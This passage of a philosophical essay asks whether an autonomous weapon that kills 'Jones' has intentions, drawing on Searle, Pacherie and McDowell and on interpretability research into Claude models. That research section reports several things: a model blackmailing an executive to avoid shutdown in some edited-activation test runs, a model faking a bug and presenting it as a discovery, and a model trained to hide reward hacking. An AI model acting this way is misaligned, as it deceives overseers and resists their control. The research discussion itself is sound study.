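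He also distinguishes attitudes active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing attitudes, which it would encode in its weights. The distinction affects how to find the target representation. In ordinary software, the entry for Jones stays in a list for weeks, where anyone can find it. If training had given a network a settled disposition to kill Jones, that disposition might not appear in its activations until Jones came into view.

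### Words that a language model does not write

The Jacobian lens, a method published in July 2026, removes one of these obstacles, at least for language models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes this work by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers found the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word now or later. To do this, they took the derivative of the final layer's activations with respect to those of an earlier layer, averaged it over a thousand prompts, and then applied the step by which the model normally turns activations into words. Applying the lens to the activations at a given point produces a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to produce there, whether or not it ever does. The list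 covers the whole vocabulary, so researchers don't have to guess in advance which words to look for.

The researchers gave the models prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared on the list, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

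A further experiment is the best demonstration I know of why a reading is not enough.

The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 several tasks involving a Spanish passage, and the word "Spanish" appeared on the list in every task. They then replaced it with "French". The model now answered "French" when asked to name the language, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The same readable state therefore affected the model's output in some tasks but not in others, and the results were similar across eight passages. So even if "Jones" is readable at the moment of firing, a different process in the network may have caused the shot.

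A model can also use information that does not appear on the list. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, which requires some record of how many characters have gone by. Yet no numbers appeared on the list until the researchers asked a question that required the count. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* warns that a misaligned behaviour might bypass these representations altogether if a model has practised it enough, so a network trained on a million simulated shootings might fire without "kill" ever appearing on the list.

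The lens also yields words, mostly single ones, rather than propositions. A test with an email assistant shows how far this could mislead a prosecutor. Sonnet 4.5, acting as the assistant, learned from a company's emails that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut the assistant down that day. Just before the model responded, the lens's list included "leverage", "threatening", "assassination" and "murder". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs.

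### What the model writes about its reasons

Written reasoning avoids this difficulty because it comes in sentences. A system can write that Jones is at the gate and that he ought to die, and label the first a belief and the second a goal. Chalmers calls such text "pre-interpreted", but he notes that it can be unfaithful, meaning it misdescribes the process that produced the answer. In work he cites by Turpin and colleagues (2023), models' stated reasons for their answers were often false. The text is also likely to leave out important attitudes. And if a system does not normally reason in writing, an explanation requested afterwards played no part in the action.

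In the email test, Sonnet 4.5 wrote in 71% of runs that the scenario was a test. The lens had already shown "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the emails. When the researchers removed the patterns for these and about two dozen related words, the model wrote that it was in a test in only 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). What it had written about the test therefore reflected an inner state that affected its behaviour. That state was not the whole explanation, because the model still refused in most of the altered runs, often writing that blackmail was wrong whatever its own situation. Anthropic calls the scenario "rather contrived and artificial", and the 7% rate in a model with edited activations doesn't show how often the ordinary model would blackmail anyone.

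In other cases the text lagged behind the activations or omitted something. During an internal test, Anthropic's researchers asked Opus 4.6 to find a bug in some software. When it failed, it decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course, and "fake" before any word suggesting deception had appeared in its text. The researchers also examined a model that another team had trained to exploit supposed biases in its own grading system and to conceal this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's list of words for this model even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", but never in the list for a comparison model. This is mildly encouraging for anyone looking for a standing goal, since the goal left traces even when the model had no opportunity to act on it. But the researchers already knew the hidden goal, which makes two words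 in a long list much easier to notice.

Written reasoning is probably most trustworthy when the model could not have managed without it. When the researchers suppressed the most active of these word patterns throughout a run, Sonnet 4.5 got much worse at answering mathematical problems directly, but its performance fell far less when it could write out the steps. They think writing replaced some of the reasoning the model would otherwise have had to do internally. If a computer had to plan a long route to Jones through a guarded building, its notes might therefore be part of how it actually worked out the route. Pulling the trigger when he appears is much simpler and might need no notes.

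### What this evidence could establish about Jones

An investigator would first need the network's exact weights, the images it received, anything it wrote, and a record of any random choices it made. With these, the investigator could replay the killing and intervene in that episode. This matters because published success rates are averages. Even if an edit works in 70% of trials, the state it targets may not have mattered when Jones died.

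The representation of Jones's location is the easiest to establish. If a probe can read his position from the network's internal state, and changing that state moves the aim in the replay, then the network represented where he was and the shot depended on that representation. The Sokoban work suggests that an investigator could test for a planned shot in a similar way. A planned shot is the closest thing in such a network to the command.

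To test the target representation, he could swap the pattern for Jones with the pattern for Brown while leaving both men where they are. If the weapon then fires at Brown instead of Jones, the shot depended on who the man was, not just on somebody standing at the gate. A single swap that also redirected the search and any second shot would be stronger evidence, because it would suggest that all of these drew on one representation of Jones rather than on separate records that the network might have matched up wrongly. Anthropic's researchers got this kind of result when they swapped "France" for "China" and the capital, language and continent all changed together. However, across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the basic swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials.

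Even a successful exchange would not show whether the network represented Jones's death or only a hit on him, and the experiments on cheese and boxes offer no way to tell these apart. The investigator also could not clear the computer just because he found no target representation. He might have looked for the wrong thing, the network might hold several copies of the representation, or the behaviour might be so well practised that it no longer passes through any state he can read.

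If the computer wrote "I will kill Jones" before it fired, an investigator should treat the sentence as a lead and test it like any other state. The investigator could delete the sentence or change the name during a replay, then let the replay continue from there. If the weapon still fires at Jones, the sentence was not necessary for the shot, though it may still accurately report the state that was necessary.

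## Identifying the intention-in-action

If the investigator has shown that the shot depended on the entry for Jones, the computer has something like Davidson's primary reason. The investigator must still find a counterpart to the intention-in-action with which Smith swings the weapon. Searle's analysis of that state, in a 1979 paper and his 1983 book *Intentionality*, is specific enough that the computer's three representations can be tested against it.

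### What the two intentions contain

Searle (1983), in *Intention and action*, starts from the idea that an intention is satisfied if the person performs the action it represents, but soon finds this too broad. Zaibert (2003), in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, repeats Searle's example of a man who intends to weigh 160 pounds by Christmas. The man may succeed, but weighing 160 pounds is not an action he has performed.

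Searle's better account writes out what each kind of intention contains. For raising an arm, *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning* gives the two contents roughly as follows:

- Prior intention: I raise my arm, and this prior intention causes me to raise it.
- Intention-in-action: my arm goes up, and this intention-in-action causes it to go up.

Searle takes an action to be an intention-in-action together with the bodily movement it causes. A prior intention is therefore about the whole action, while an intention-in-action is only about the movement, such as that of an arm. Pacherie (2000), in *The content of intentions*, quotes two further differences. A prior intention represents its object in advance, much as a memory represents a flower that is no longer in view, whereas an intention-in-action "presents" the movement directly, as seeing presents the flower. An intention-in-action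 is also more specific. Smith can decide on Monday to hit Jones without deciding how fast to swing, but on Tuesday his arm has to come down at a particular speed.

The closest ordinary word for an intention-in-action is "trying". Searle holds that every action has an intention-in-action, even when a man thinking about a philosophical problem suddenly gets up and paces about the room.

When an intention-in-action is conscious, Searle calls the consciousness of it an experience of acting. William James described a patient with an anaesthetised arm who closed his eyes and tried to raise it while someone held it down. When he opened his eyes, he was surprised to find that it had not moved. He had the experience of acting without the movement. Wilder Penfield found the reverse when he stimulated patients' motor cortex with an electrode. The hand moved, and the patient felt it move but reported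 no experience of moving it. It would be very hard to establish that a computer has an experience of acting, but Searle does not require one, since an intention-in-action can also be unconscious.

### Why an intention has to refer to itself

Both contents contain the word "this", which refers to the intention itself. Searle calls the feature causal self-reference. Because of it, Smith has not carried out his intention if a bus kills Jones first. Desires lack this feature since, as Zaibert points out, if I wish for my house to be painted, my wish comes true no matter who paints it.

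The philosopher Roderick Chisholm's example of a murderous nephew shows why this condition is needed. A man wants to kill his uncle to inherit a fortune. The thought agitates him so much that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. He meant to kill his uncle and did, but not by carrying out his intention.

If the car had merely skidded on ice, the self-referential condition that "this intention causes it" would be enough to explain why the killing was not intentional, because the intention would have played no part in the death. But in Chisholm's version, the nephew's intention made him nervous, and his nerves caused the death, so the condition needs to be more exact. Searle's two-stage account helps by requiring the prior intention to kill the uncle to work through an intention-in-action. The nephew had no intention-in-action of hitting anybody,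 and was probably trying to keep the car on the road.

A computer could kill Jones in the same deviant way. Suppose Jones is on the target list, and the search for him uses so much power that the voltage drops. The drop trips a relay, which fires the weapon while it happens to be pointing at Jones. This case is harder for the investigator than an ordinary surge, because if he deletes Jones's entry and replays the inputs on the same hardware, the search does not run and the weapon does not fire. This test works well for an idle entry, but here it would wrongly suggest that the computer killed Jones for a reason. The investigator also has to trace how the entry led to the shot.

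Even an intention-in-action can cause its movement in the wrong way. Pacherie adapts a case from Searle in which electrodes on a man's scalp detect his intention-in-action to raise his arm. They switch on a magnet in the ceiling, which pulls up his metal watch and his arm with it. His intention-in-action causes his arm to go up, as the formula requires, yet neither Searle nor Pacherie counts the intention as satisfied. Pacherie concludes that its content must include the kind of process by which the arm is to go up. The equivalent for the computer would be a command to kill Jones whose radio signal sets off an old mine under his feet before the weapon can move. The command would kill Jones without the system having executed it.

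In Pacherie's other case, a speaker begins to reach for a glass of water at 10:00, but a loud noise startles her and she forgets about it. At 10:05 she forms a new intention to drink and does so. The glass and her body are where they were before, so her movement also fits the earlier intention, but she acted only on the later one. The same distinction could decide who is responsible for Jones's death. Suppose an operator approves a command at 10:00, the system aborts it because a child walks past, and at 10:05 the system issues an identical command without asking him. If the log records only the words of the commands, nobody can tell which one the weapon carried out. The log needs to record a separate number for each command and the number of the command that released the shot.

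### Princip's shot

In June 1914 Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo. Searle uses the shooting to show how much a single intention can cover. Princip pulled the trigger, fired the gun, shot the Archduke, killed him, struck a blow against Austria and avenged Serbia. These all describe one act, and Princip intended it under every description, expecting to do the later things by doing the earlier ones. He also moved some air molecules and helped to start the First World War, but intended neither.

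Searle adds to Davidson's point about the prowler that the intended descriptions of an action form an ordered chain. An investigator can ask where that chain stops in each direction.

For the computer, the chain might be that it sent a current to the trigger motor, fired, hit the man at p, q, r, killed Jones, and made Jones's wife a widow. The system may represent nothing beyond the hit, in which case its chain would stop before the killing, the part that matters to a court. The chain probably also extends further down than a person's would. Princip had no idea which muscle fibres he was contracting, whereas a weapon controller may well represent the motor current to three decimal places.

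### The three candidates

The target representation, that Jones is to be killed, exists for weeks before the weapon moves. It plays no part in guiding the movement, so it is not an intention-in-action. It is not clearly a prior intention either, because it does not specify who is to kill him. It might be satisfied whoever kills Jones, just as the wish to have one's house painted is satisfied whoever paints it. The investigator could check this by telling a copy of the system that a bus has killed Jones. If the software marks the target as complete, the representation is a standing goal, closer to Smith's desire than to his intention. If the software records a failed mission, the representation looks more like an intention that this system should kill him.

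The command to execute lethal force against Jones at least specifies an action for the system to perform, but it may only start that action. If the weapon controller reads the command, deletes it and then continues without it, the command caused the strike but did not guide it. Searle's later work, as *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning* summarises it, places a gap between deciding to do something and trying to do it. A queued command that a safety check may still cancel lies on the deciding side of that gap. It resembles an order that one part of the system gives another before the system tries to shoot.

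The best candidate for the intention-in-action is a control state, which Powers does not mention. Many weapons would need one. It is a continuously updated record of the difference between where the weapon points and where the target is, and the controller uses it to correct the aim. This state exists during the strike, causes and guides the movement, and is very specific about speed and angle. It ends when the strike ends. It would last until impact in a guided missile, while in a gun it lasts until the bullet leaves the barrel.

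The control state may represent only an error of 0.4 degrees to the left, and not killing, a person, or Jones. This is a smaller problem than it seems, because on Searle's formula the object of an intention-in-action is only a movement. Smith's intention-in-action could in principle be just the intention that his arm should come down. It is part of a murder because of its connection with his intention to kill Jones, and the control state needs a similar connection with the target entry.

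The investigator should ask whether the strike continued to depend on the entry, as well as whether the entry set the control state going. If he removes Jones from the list halfway through a replay and the weapon turns aside, the entry was still governing the strike. If the weapon carries on, the controller was using only what it received at the start. That would make the control state a much poorer match for the intention Powers attributes to Smith, but it would not prove that the system had no intention to kill Jones, since a person can also start a blow that he cannot stop.

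### When Jones moves

A person who is trying to hit something usually corrects his movement when the thing moves. We can test the computer for this in a simulation. The investigator moves Jones during the strike and checks whether the computer corrects its action. He then varies the scene to find out under which description it does so.

| What happens during the strike | What the weapon does | What it was apparently trying to hit |
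|---|---|---|
| Jones steps two metres to the left | It stays on p, q, r | A place |
| Jones steps two metres to the left | It follows him | Jones, or a person, or a warm moving shape |
| Brown walks between Jones and the weapon | It switches to Brown | The nearest person |
| Jones and Brown exchange coats | It follows Jones's old coat | Whoever wears that coat |
| Jones and Brown exchange coats | It stays with Jones | Jones |

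An investigator could easily stop too early, at the second row. A heat-seeking missile would follow Jones, but it would follow a stove equally well. Following him shows that the system was guided, but only the exchanges begin to show what it was guided towards. Even the last row leaves some doubt, because the system might have recognised Jones's hat. The investigator would have to keep exchanging things until he ran out of plausible alternatives. He still wouldn't know whether the system was trying to kill Jones or only to hit him.

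He also has to test the system during the period when the controller could still change the aim. Nobody can steer a bullet, so a gun that fails to follow Jones after firing is no worse in this respect than Princip. If the whole strike takes less time than one camera update, the weapon cannot follow anyone, and he learns nothing from the test.

Zaibert's example of a murder plan gives another reason why correction matters. Robert, flying from New York to Seattle, works out that the plane will be over Chicago 90 minutes after take-off. Lisa lives in Chicago, so he opens a door at that moment and drops a heavy stone, which kills her. Robert intended to kill Lisa, tried to and succeeded, and her death was not exactly an accident. Yet Zaibert thinks it is not at all clear that he killed her intentionally. Robert seems to lack control over whether the stone hits her. A system that fires on a timer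 at the corner where Jones sometimes buys his newspaper would be in a similar position, though with much better odds of hitting him.

Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, goes further and argues that philosophers should stop trying to rescue causal theories of action from cases like the nephew's. He starts instead from the intuition that control identifies agency, and takes up Harry Frankfurt's idea that an agent guides his behaviour when he acts. The tracking test suits this view well because it measures guidance directly. It would also show that nothing was steering the weapon when the computer's voltage dropped. But an investigator who accepts Di Nucci's view still needs causal interventions, such as exchanging the network's pattern for Jones with its pattern for Brown, to find out which state did the guiding.

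### From "kill Jones" to motor currents

If the control state is the computer's intention-in-action, it is unlike the other two representations, which Powers writes as English sentences. Pacherie argues that the same difference exists in people. She thinks a prior intention and an intention-in-action differ in kind, whereas Searle describes the difference partly as a matter of detail, which suggests that adding detail to the first could turn it into the second. The prior intention uses concepts, such as the concept of raising one's arm, which covers raising it fast or slowly, hand first or elbow first. The intention-in-action has a content that a creature can have without having any such concepts. Otherwise, she says, we would have to deny that young children and animals can act.

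She specifies this content using the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod's work on motor representations, the states that prepare and guide movements. These states represent the body as something that generates force, and the goal object in terms of what one can do with it. The brain might represent the same shape as "an elongated rectangle" for recognition and as "graspable with thumb and forefinger" for action. Some of the evidence comes from a patient with brain damage who could not recognise objects but, when asked to pick them up, reached accurately and shaped her hand to fit their size. The two systems are not completely separate, because someone who wants the red apple among green ones needs the recognition system to find it.

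A motor representation also changes during the action. When you lift a glass, you begin with an estimate of its weight and correct your grip once you feel it. Pacherie points out that the intention-in-action brings about the situation in which this information becomes available. A weapon does something similar if it turns its camera towards Jones, gets a better view of him and then refines its aim, but not if it calculates everything beforehand and then moves blindly.

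Pacherie's account makes it easier for the computer to have an intention-in-action and harder for it to have a prior intention. A control state is not ruled out as an intention-in-action merely because it lacks the concept of killing. But she holds that forming a prior intention requires concepts of actions and a conscious grasp of one's own intentions-in-action. The entry "Jones is to be killed" may be only a string of characters that the software compares with other strings, even though it looks more sophisticated than the control state because we can read it.

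Her account also removes a worry about self-reference. David Armstrong, Tyler Burge and McDowell all objected that Searle attributed too sophisticated a thought to ordinary agents. A dog that fetches a ball surely does not think about its own intention and what that intention causes. Searle replied that the formula is the theorist's description of the content, not how the agent represents it. Pacherie tries to show how this could be so. Her intention-in-action represents the action as a certain process and contains perceptions tied to a particular moment, such as seeing the glass there now. Because those perceptions are steps in the process, they tie the intention to one occasion without an explicit "this". If she is right, the investigator need not look for a line of code in which the computer refers to its own command. It is enough that the control state uses the current camera input to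 produce the next correction.

Pacherie later divided intentions into three levels. A distal intention is a plan for the future, a proximal intention starts the action and fits it to the present situation, and a motor intention controls the fine detail of the movement. All three can operate at once, with the higher levels setting goals for the lower. This scheme fits the computer better than Searle's pair does. The target entry is at best distal, the control state is motor, and the command falls naturally between them. But to count as proximal, the command would have to both start the strike and keep checking it against the situation, so that it could, for example, break off the strike when a child runs into the line of fire.

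Adding a level does not explain how the levels are coordinated, which Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia call the interface problem. An intention has the form of a sentence, unlike a motor representation, so one cannot simply pass its content to the other. Yet when someone acts successfully, it is no coincidence that both are directed at the same outcome. Part of their answer is that an intention can refer to an action by deferring to a motor representation of it, roughly as one might say "do *that*" while pointing.

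How a plan connects to the movements that carry it out is a puzzle about the mind in people, but in ordinary software someone has written the interface. A routine looks up Jones in the target list, gets a tracking number from the sensors and passes it to the weapon controller, which handles only angles. Engineers can therefore read the code that connects "kill Jones" to "0.4 degrees left". This routine can also mistake the baker for the arms dealer, in which case no intention to kill the man who dies runs through the whole system. A trained network may have no such routine, so the investigator would have to intervene on the network to show that its plan and its movements concern the same man.

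### One intention or several

Searle, Pacherie and the engineers all divide the killing into separate states, each of which causes the next. McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, thinks this is a mistake. He considers a woman who stands on a kerb and intends to cross when the light turns green. On Searle's account, the green light makes her prior intention generate new intentions, directed at the movements of her legs. McDowell finds it more natural to say that she has one intention throughout, to cross the street, which becomes an intention-in-action when the light changes.

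McDowell supports this with the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy's point that the woman, halfway across, still intends to get to the other side. Searle therefore has to say that what remains of her prior intention keeps producing new intentions for her legs. On McDowell's account, she has a single intention throughout, with more of the crossing behind it and less ahead as she goes. Her particular movements, such as stepping over a hole, are forms this intention briefly takes.

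If McDowell is right, the investigator should ask whether one intention lasts from the planning to the shot, rather than choose among the target, the command and the control state. McDowell thinks this takes the ability to keep track of time, to keep track of one's progress and to move as the action requires. A system would do fairly well by this standard if it kept a record for Jones that changed from "planned" to "searching" to "in sight" to "one shot fired", and every part of the system consulted the record and adjusted. A system that passed a number from the list to the controller and kept no further record might kill Jones just as efficiently, but it would not keep track of its progress.

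McDowell also holds that an intention-in-action is the acting itself, described in a way that brings out its psychological side, and not a separate item that causes the movement. On this view, an investigator who searched the weapon's memory for the intention would be looking for the wrong sort of thing. This fits badly with Powers's account, which requires intentional states that cause the harm. McDowell doesn't discuss machines in the lecture, and his account doesn't easily extend to them, because he reserves intention for animals that are at least "proto-rational". He allows that the cat in Elizabeth Anscombe's example intends to catch the bird it is stalking, though it can't say why it is creeping along. We explain what the cat does now by a future in which it has the bird. We could explain the weapon's movements in the same way, by a future in which it has hit Jones, but it is less clear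 whether the explanation would be true of the machine or merely useful to us.

### The robot's raised arm

Searle denies that computers have any intentions, whatever their control states do. Wittgenstein asked what is left over if one subtracts the fact that my arm went up from the fact that I raised it, and Searle answers that my intention is. Hauser (1994), in *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, objects that we make the same distinction with robots. A robot's arm may go up because a technician lifts it to check its alignment or because a short circuit jerks it, just as mine may go up because a doctor lifts it or because I have a seizure. In neither case does the robot raise its arm. So either robots have intentions, or intention is not what distinguishes an action from a mere movement.

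Searle could choose the second alternative without giving up much. When the wind uproots a tree, the tree's coming up also differs from the wind's uprooting it, yet nobody credits the wind with intentions. Hauser accepts this but argues that computers act in a fuller sense than the wind does, because what they do is purposeful under some descriptions and not under others.

Hauser's example is his own computer, which sends a signal to initialise the printer. The printer is east of the computer, so in his house initialising the printer is the same event as sending electricity east. Yet the computer does it under the aspect of initialising the printer. Hauser in effect applies the tracking test, with the printer in place of Jones. If he moved the printer to the west side, the computer would still initialise it, and the signal would go west. He takes the program to support such predictions much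 as a person's purposes do.

The example establishes less than Hauser wants. A river that flows south would flow west if the valley sloped that way, so "it flows downhill" explains its course better than "it flows south" does, but it doesn't follow that the river aims to flow downhill. One description can predict a thing's behaviour better than another even if the thing represents nothing under that description. The computer differs from the river in having internal states that stand for the printer and that an investigator can alter separately from the printer. The argument depends on those states as well as the predictions, so exchanging Jones and Brown inside the network is better evidence than exchanging them in the street.

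Searle holds that we speak of computers only "as if" they acted. *Intentionality and Perception* (Jafarov, 2019) explains that Searle recognises intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality, and that only the intrinsic kind belongs to mental states. We might say that water tries to reach the bottom of a hill by seeking the line of least resistance, but it is not really trying. Searle warns that if we took such talk literally for computers, we would have to take it literally for water too, and then everything would have a mind.

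Hauser replies that not all such talk is equally figurative. "DOS recognized the print command" sounds like a plain report, while "DOS maliciously erased my files because it hates me" is obviously a joke. Searle has to treat both as metaphor, along with the statements that calculators calculate and that a chess computer plays chess. Hauser thinks Searle must therefore show that these ordinary verbs have a second, figurative meaning whenever the subject is a machine. Hauser is probably right that Searle overestimates the risk that taking some of this talk literally will lead us to take all of it literally. Water does not pass the tests that the weapon passes, so we can attribute more to the weapon than to water without saying that it hates Jones. But the two remarks about DOS show only that we find one more natural, and that may be because we have stopped noticing that it is a metaphor.

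The philosopher Keith Gunderson, replying to Hauser, accepts that programmed machines which move themselves really act. He denies that they have the mental properties their acts seem to indicate, because we are intuitively convinced that they are not conscious. He concludes that acts can be "dementalized", meaning performed without a mind. On this view the computer may really have shot Jones, but the control state that guided the shot was not an intention. That would distinguish the shooting from a surge, but it would not satisfy Powers, who requires the killer to have intentional states. Hauser answers that what these machines do is prima facie evidence of mental properties, and that an intuition about consciousness is too weak to override it. This reply would have less force against an argument that the computer's states get their meaning entirely from its programmers.

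## Deciding whether the intentions are the computer's own

A sceptic can accept everything the investigator has found so far and still deny that the computer intended to kill Jones. Somebody typed "Jones is to be killed" into the target list, and somebody else wrote the routine that acts on the entry. The entry may be about killing Jones only in the way that a note with the same words on Smith's fridge would be. The note would have a meaning because Smith can read and write, and it wouldn't give the fridge an intention to kill Jones.

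Powers raises this objection himself, but he combines two complaints. The first, about meaning, is that people created the computer's rules and commands outside it and then imposed them on it. The second, about origin, is that the computer, given its program, "couldn't have done otherwise". These need separate answers, because a belief can come from someone else and still mean something to the person who holds it. If a hypnotist makes Smith believe that Jones is a spy, the belief means something to Smith even though it came from the hypnotist, whereas the note on the fridge means nothing to the fridge, whoever put it there.

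### Borrowed meaning

Philosophers call the aboutness of Smith's belief original intentionality, because it does not depend on anyone else's interpretation. The note's intentionality is derived, because it depends on people who write and understand notes. Powers credits this distinction to Haugeland. His own distinction between internal and external intentional states is close to it, and he sees no reason why the two distinctions must diverge.

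Powers uses "external states" to mean the meanings that people express in outward things such as speech, maps and artifacts. Even a shovel has some external intentionality, since its designer shaped the handle to suit the human hand, which is obvious when the shovel is a bad one. A computer that displays "Kernel panic!" has it too. Philosophers have traditionally held that internal states must be mental and that computers have only external ones. Powers agrees that early digital computers had only external states, but he thinks a sophisticated computer could have both kinds.

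He also borrows the philosopher Fred Dretske's example of the thermostat. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that starts the heating. Because the bend varies with the temperature and controls the heating, it is natural to say that the strip represents the temperature. If someone holds a candle under the strip, it still bends as physics requires, and it misrepresents the room's temperature only because people installed it to keep the room warm. If the computer's location representation places Jones where Brown is standing, a sceptic will likewise say that the coordinates are wrong for us, because we wanted them to track Jones, but not for the computer.

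In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) explains Powers's terms differently from how Powers does. According to Gudmunsen, a system has external intentionality when attributing beliefs and desires to it explains its behaviour well, and internal intentionality when it has an internal state that makes such explanations work. This brings in Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Powers says he is not relying on that stance.

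The two versions give different results. A shovel has external intentionality for Powers but not under the gloss, since nobody explains what a shovel does by citing its beliefs. More importantly, the gloss makes internal intentionality easy to establish, because the target entry is an internal state that makes "the computer wants to kill Jones" a good explanation of the shot. Under Powers's own version, we would still have to ask whether the entry means anything to the computer.

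### A clerk with a lever

Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980 is the best-known defence of the complaint about meaning. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an English rulebook. People outside pass in Chinese characters, and he uses the rulebook to choose which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. The people outside think they are exchanging messages with a Chinese speaker, but he understands none of the messages. A computer also handles symbols by their form alone, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

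Suppose the clerk in the room gets slips with numbers from a camera. When the number on a slip matches the one on the wall, he pulls a lever, the weapon fires and Jones dies. The clerk has followed the whole targeting program without intending to kill Jones, because he doesn't know what the numbers mean or what the lever does. Many critics reply that the understanding belongs to the whole room and not to the clerk, so the problem becomes whether a whole can understand something that its parts don't.

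In a passage that Gudmunsen reproduces, Searle denies only that anything could think "solely in virtue of being a computer with the right sort of program". He says that machines can obviously think, because "we are precisely such machines", and that an artificial machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too. Finding all three representations in the program would therefore not have convinced him that the intentions were the computer's own. He would also have wanted to know whether the hardware can do what a brain does.

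It is hard to see how anyone would check this. Searle presented the argument in *Minds, brains, and programs*. In a 1980 commentary on that article, Grover Maxwell reports Searle's belief that only beings capable of conscious states can have intentional states. Searle said he did not know how to demonstrate it. Another commentator on the article asks how Searle would know that he had built a mind out of silicon, unless he had an abstract description of what it shared with human minds. The objection seems fair, because such a description would probably cover how the mind is organised, and a program might reproduce that organisation.

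Powers thinks he can prove that intentional states do not require consciousness, because a book contains "intentional entities" and is not conscious. But a book has only external intentionality, which no one supposed required the book to be conscious. His example leaves open whether internal states require consciousness, as Searle believed they do.

Searle also asked why a computer with meanings of its own should produce output in English that we happen to understand. Powers replies that he is concerned with the states inside the computer, not the sentences it displays for us. The Jones case supports him. An engineer could replace "Jones is to be killed" with "7731" throughout the software and the weapon would fire just as before, because the English was only for the engineers. If the entry means anything to the computer, that meaning must depend at least partly on how the entry connects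 the camera to the weapon.

### Four steps towards states of its own

Powers spreads his case for internal states in computers over several pages. In order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Whatever made human beings moral agents is entirely material, so there is no soul or other non-physical ingredient that a computer must lack.
2. If we look among a computer's hardware and software states and find no reasons there, this proves nothing, because we do not find reasons among a person's brain states either.
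3. We have no evidence that a computer's internal states are not meaningful to it.
4. A child also gets its blueprint and its lessons from other people, yet it comes to have intentional states of its own.

The materialist premise removes the objection that computers have no souls. It does not answer Searle, who also thinks that we are machines. And it leaves open a possibility Gudmunsen considers, that intentional states are structures found only in biological systems. If they are, materialism could still be true, but Jones's computer would have no intentions.

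To support the second step, Powers imagines that we put a man who has behaved strangely into a brain scanner and tell him that the scan explains his behaviour. Powers thinks this misses the point, because the man's reasons are his beliefs, desires and plans, not his brain activity. This is a good reply to someone who opens a computer and says there are only voltages inside. But we already had grounds for thinking that the man had reasons, because he can tell us about them and each of us knows from our own case what it is to have them. The comparison shows that the hardware is the wrong place to look for a computer's reasons, but it doesn't show that the computer has any.

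The third step is the weakest. Powers asks what evidence could justify the claim that the computer's states mean nothing to it, and answers, "I can think of none." This puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. Taken alone, the argument would also apply to the thermostat, since we have no evidence that the bend in its strip means nothing to it. Powers needs a positive reason to treat the computer differently.

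He also treats "meaningful to it" as equivalent to "the states that caused it to act", but these are separate claims. An investigator can use replays to test the causal claim for a computer, though not for Smith, because nobody can rerun his evening. Replays can't test whether the entry means anything to the computer.

Powers quotes a condition from Haugeland that might exclude the thermostat. Haugeland says that a thing cannot have original intentionality unless it can think about itself and its own thoughts, or about other people's thoughts, the difference between truth and error, or norms and values. The thermostat fails this condition. The computer as Powers describes it seems to fail too, because its three representations concern a place, a man and an action. It would come closer if it recorded that it had been wrong about where Jones was and then relied less on the camera that had misled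 it. Powers adds that an agent cannot think about norms unless it can have original intentionality, but this would show that the computer has original intentionality only if we already knew that it thinks about norms.

The comparison with a child helps answer the complaint about origin. Smith's parents gave him his genes and may have taught him to hate the Jones family, but his intention to kill Jones is still his, not theirs. So a mental state can have outside causes and still belong to the person who has it. The comparison does less to answer the complaint about meaning, because nobody doubted that a child's thoughts mean something to the child.

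The comparison with a child also fits some computers better than others. Powers stresses that DNA leaves much of a child's development undetermined and that the child's experiences help to shape its reasons. A network that learned from its own experience has something like an upbringing, but a program with a fixed firing rule and a list that a commander typed in has very little of one. Typing in the list also has no parallel in raising a child, because a parent can't insert a belief directly.

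### A designer who wanted Jones dead

The comparison is harder if the child has a designer. Suppose a scientist with perfect foresight assembles the embryo that becomes Smith, choosing every gene so that Smith will kill Jones thirty years later. Smith grows up normally, comes to hate Jones, thinks it over and kills him. Philosophers call such stories design cases and use them to ask whether a designed agent can be responsible for what it does.

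Smith's intention clearly means something to him, so only its origin is in doubt. On non-historical accounts, his responsibility depends on how he now reasons and controls himself, so the scientist makes no difference. On historical accounts, an agent's past can undermine its responsibility. One might think that the scientist covertly manipulated Smith and that this excuses him, even though he never felt any pressure.

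A non-historical account would allow a designed computer to be responsible if it had the right present abilities. Historical accounts also leave some room for this, but they restrict the designer, who might, for example, have to leave the computer's values open enough for later experience to shape them. These restrictions could make a responsible computer much harder to build. Gudmunsen's thesis argues that designed systems are generally not autonomous enough to be responsible, apart from some special kinds of design, and that artificial agents would do better to evolve.

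In the case of Jones's computer, it matters how closely the makers aimed at his death. A commander who enters Jones's name is like the scientist, though the commander needs no foresight. A company is more like a parent if it trains a system to guard a building and then finds that the system has singled out Jones after watching him for a month.

### Thinking "I shall kill Jones"

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that computers cannot act at all. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, reconstructs her argument:

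1. An original agent, meaning one whose agency does not derive from a designer's, must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines necessarily lack such a perspective.
4. So machines cannot be original agents.

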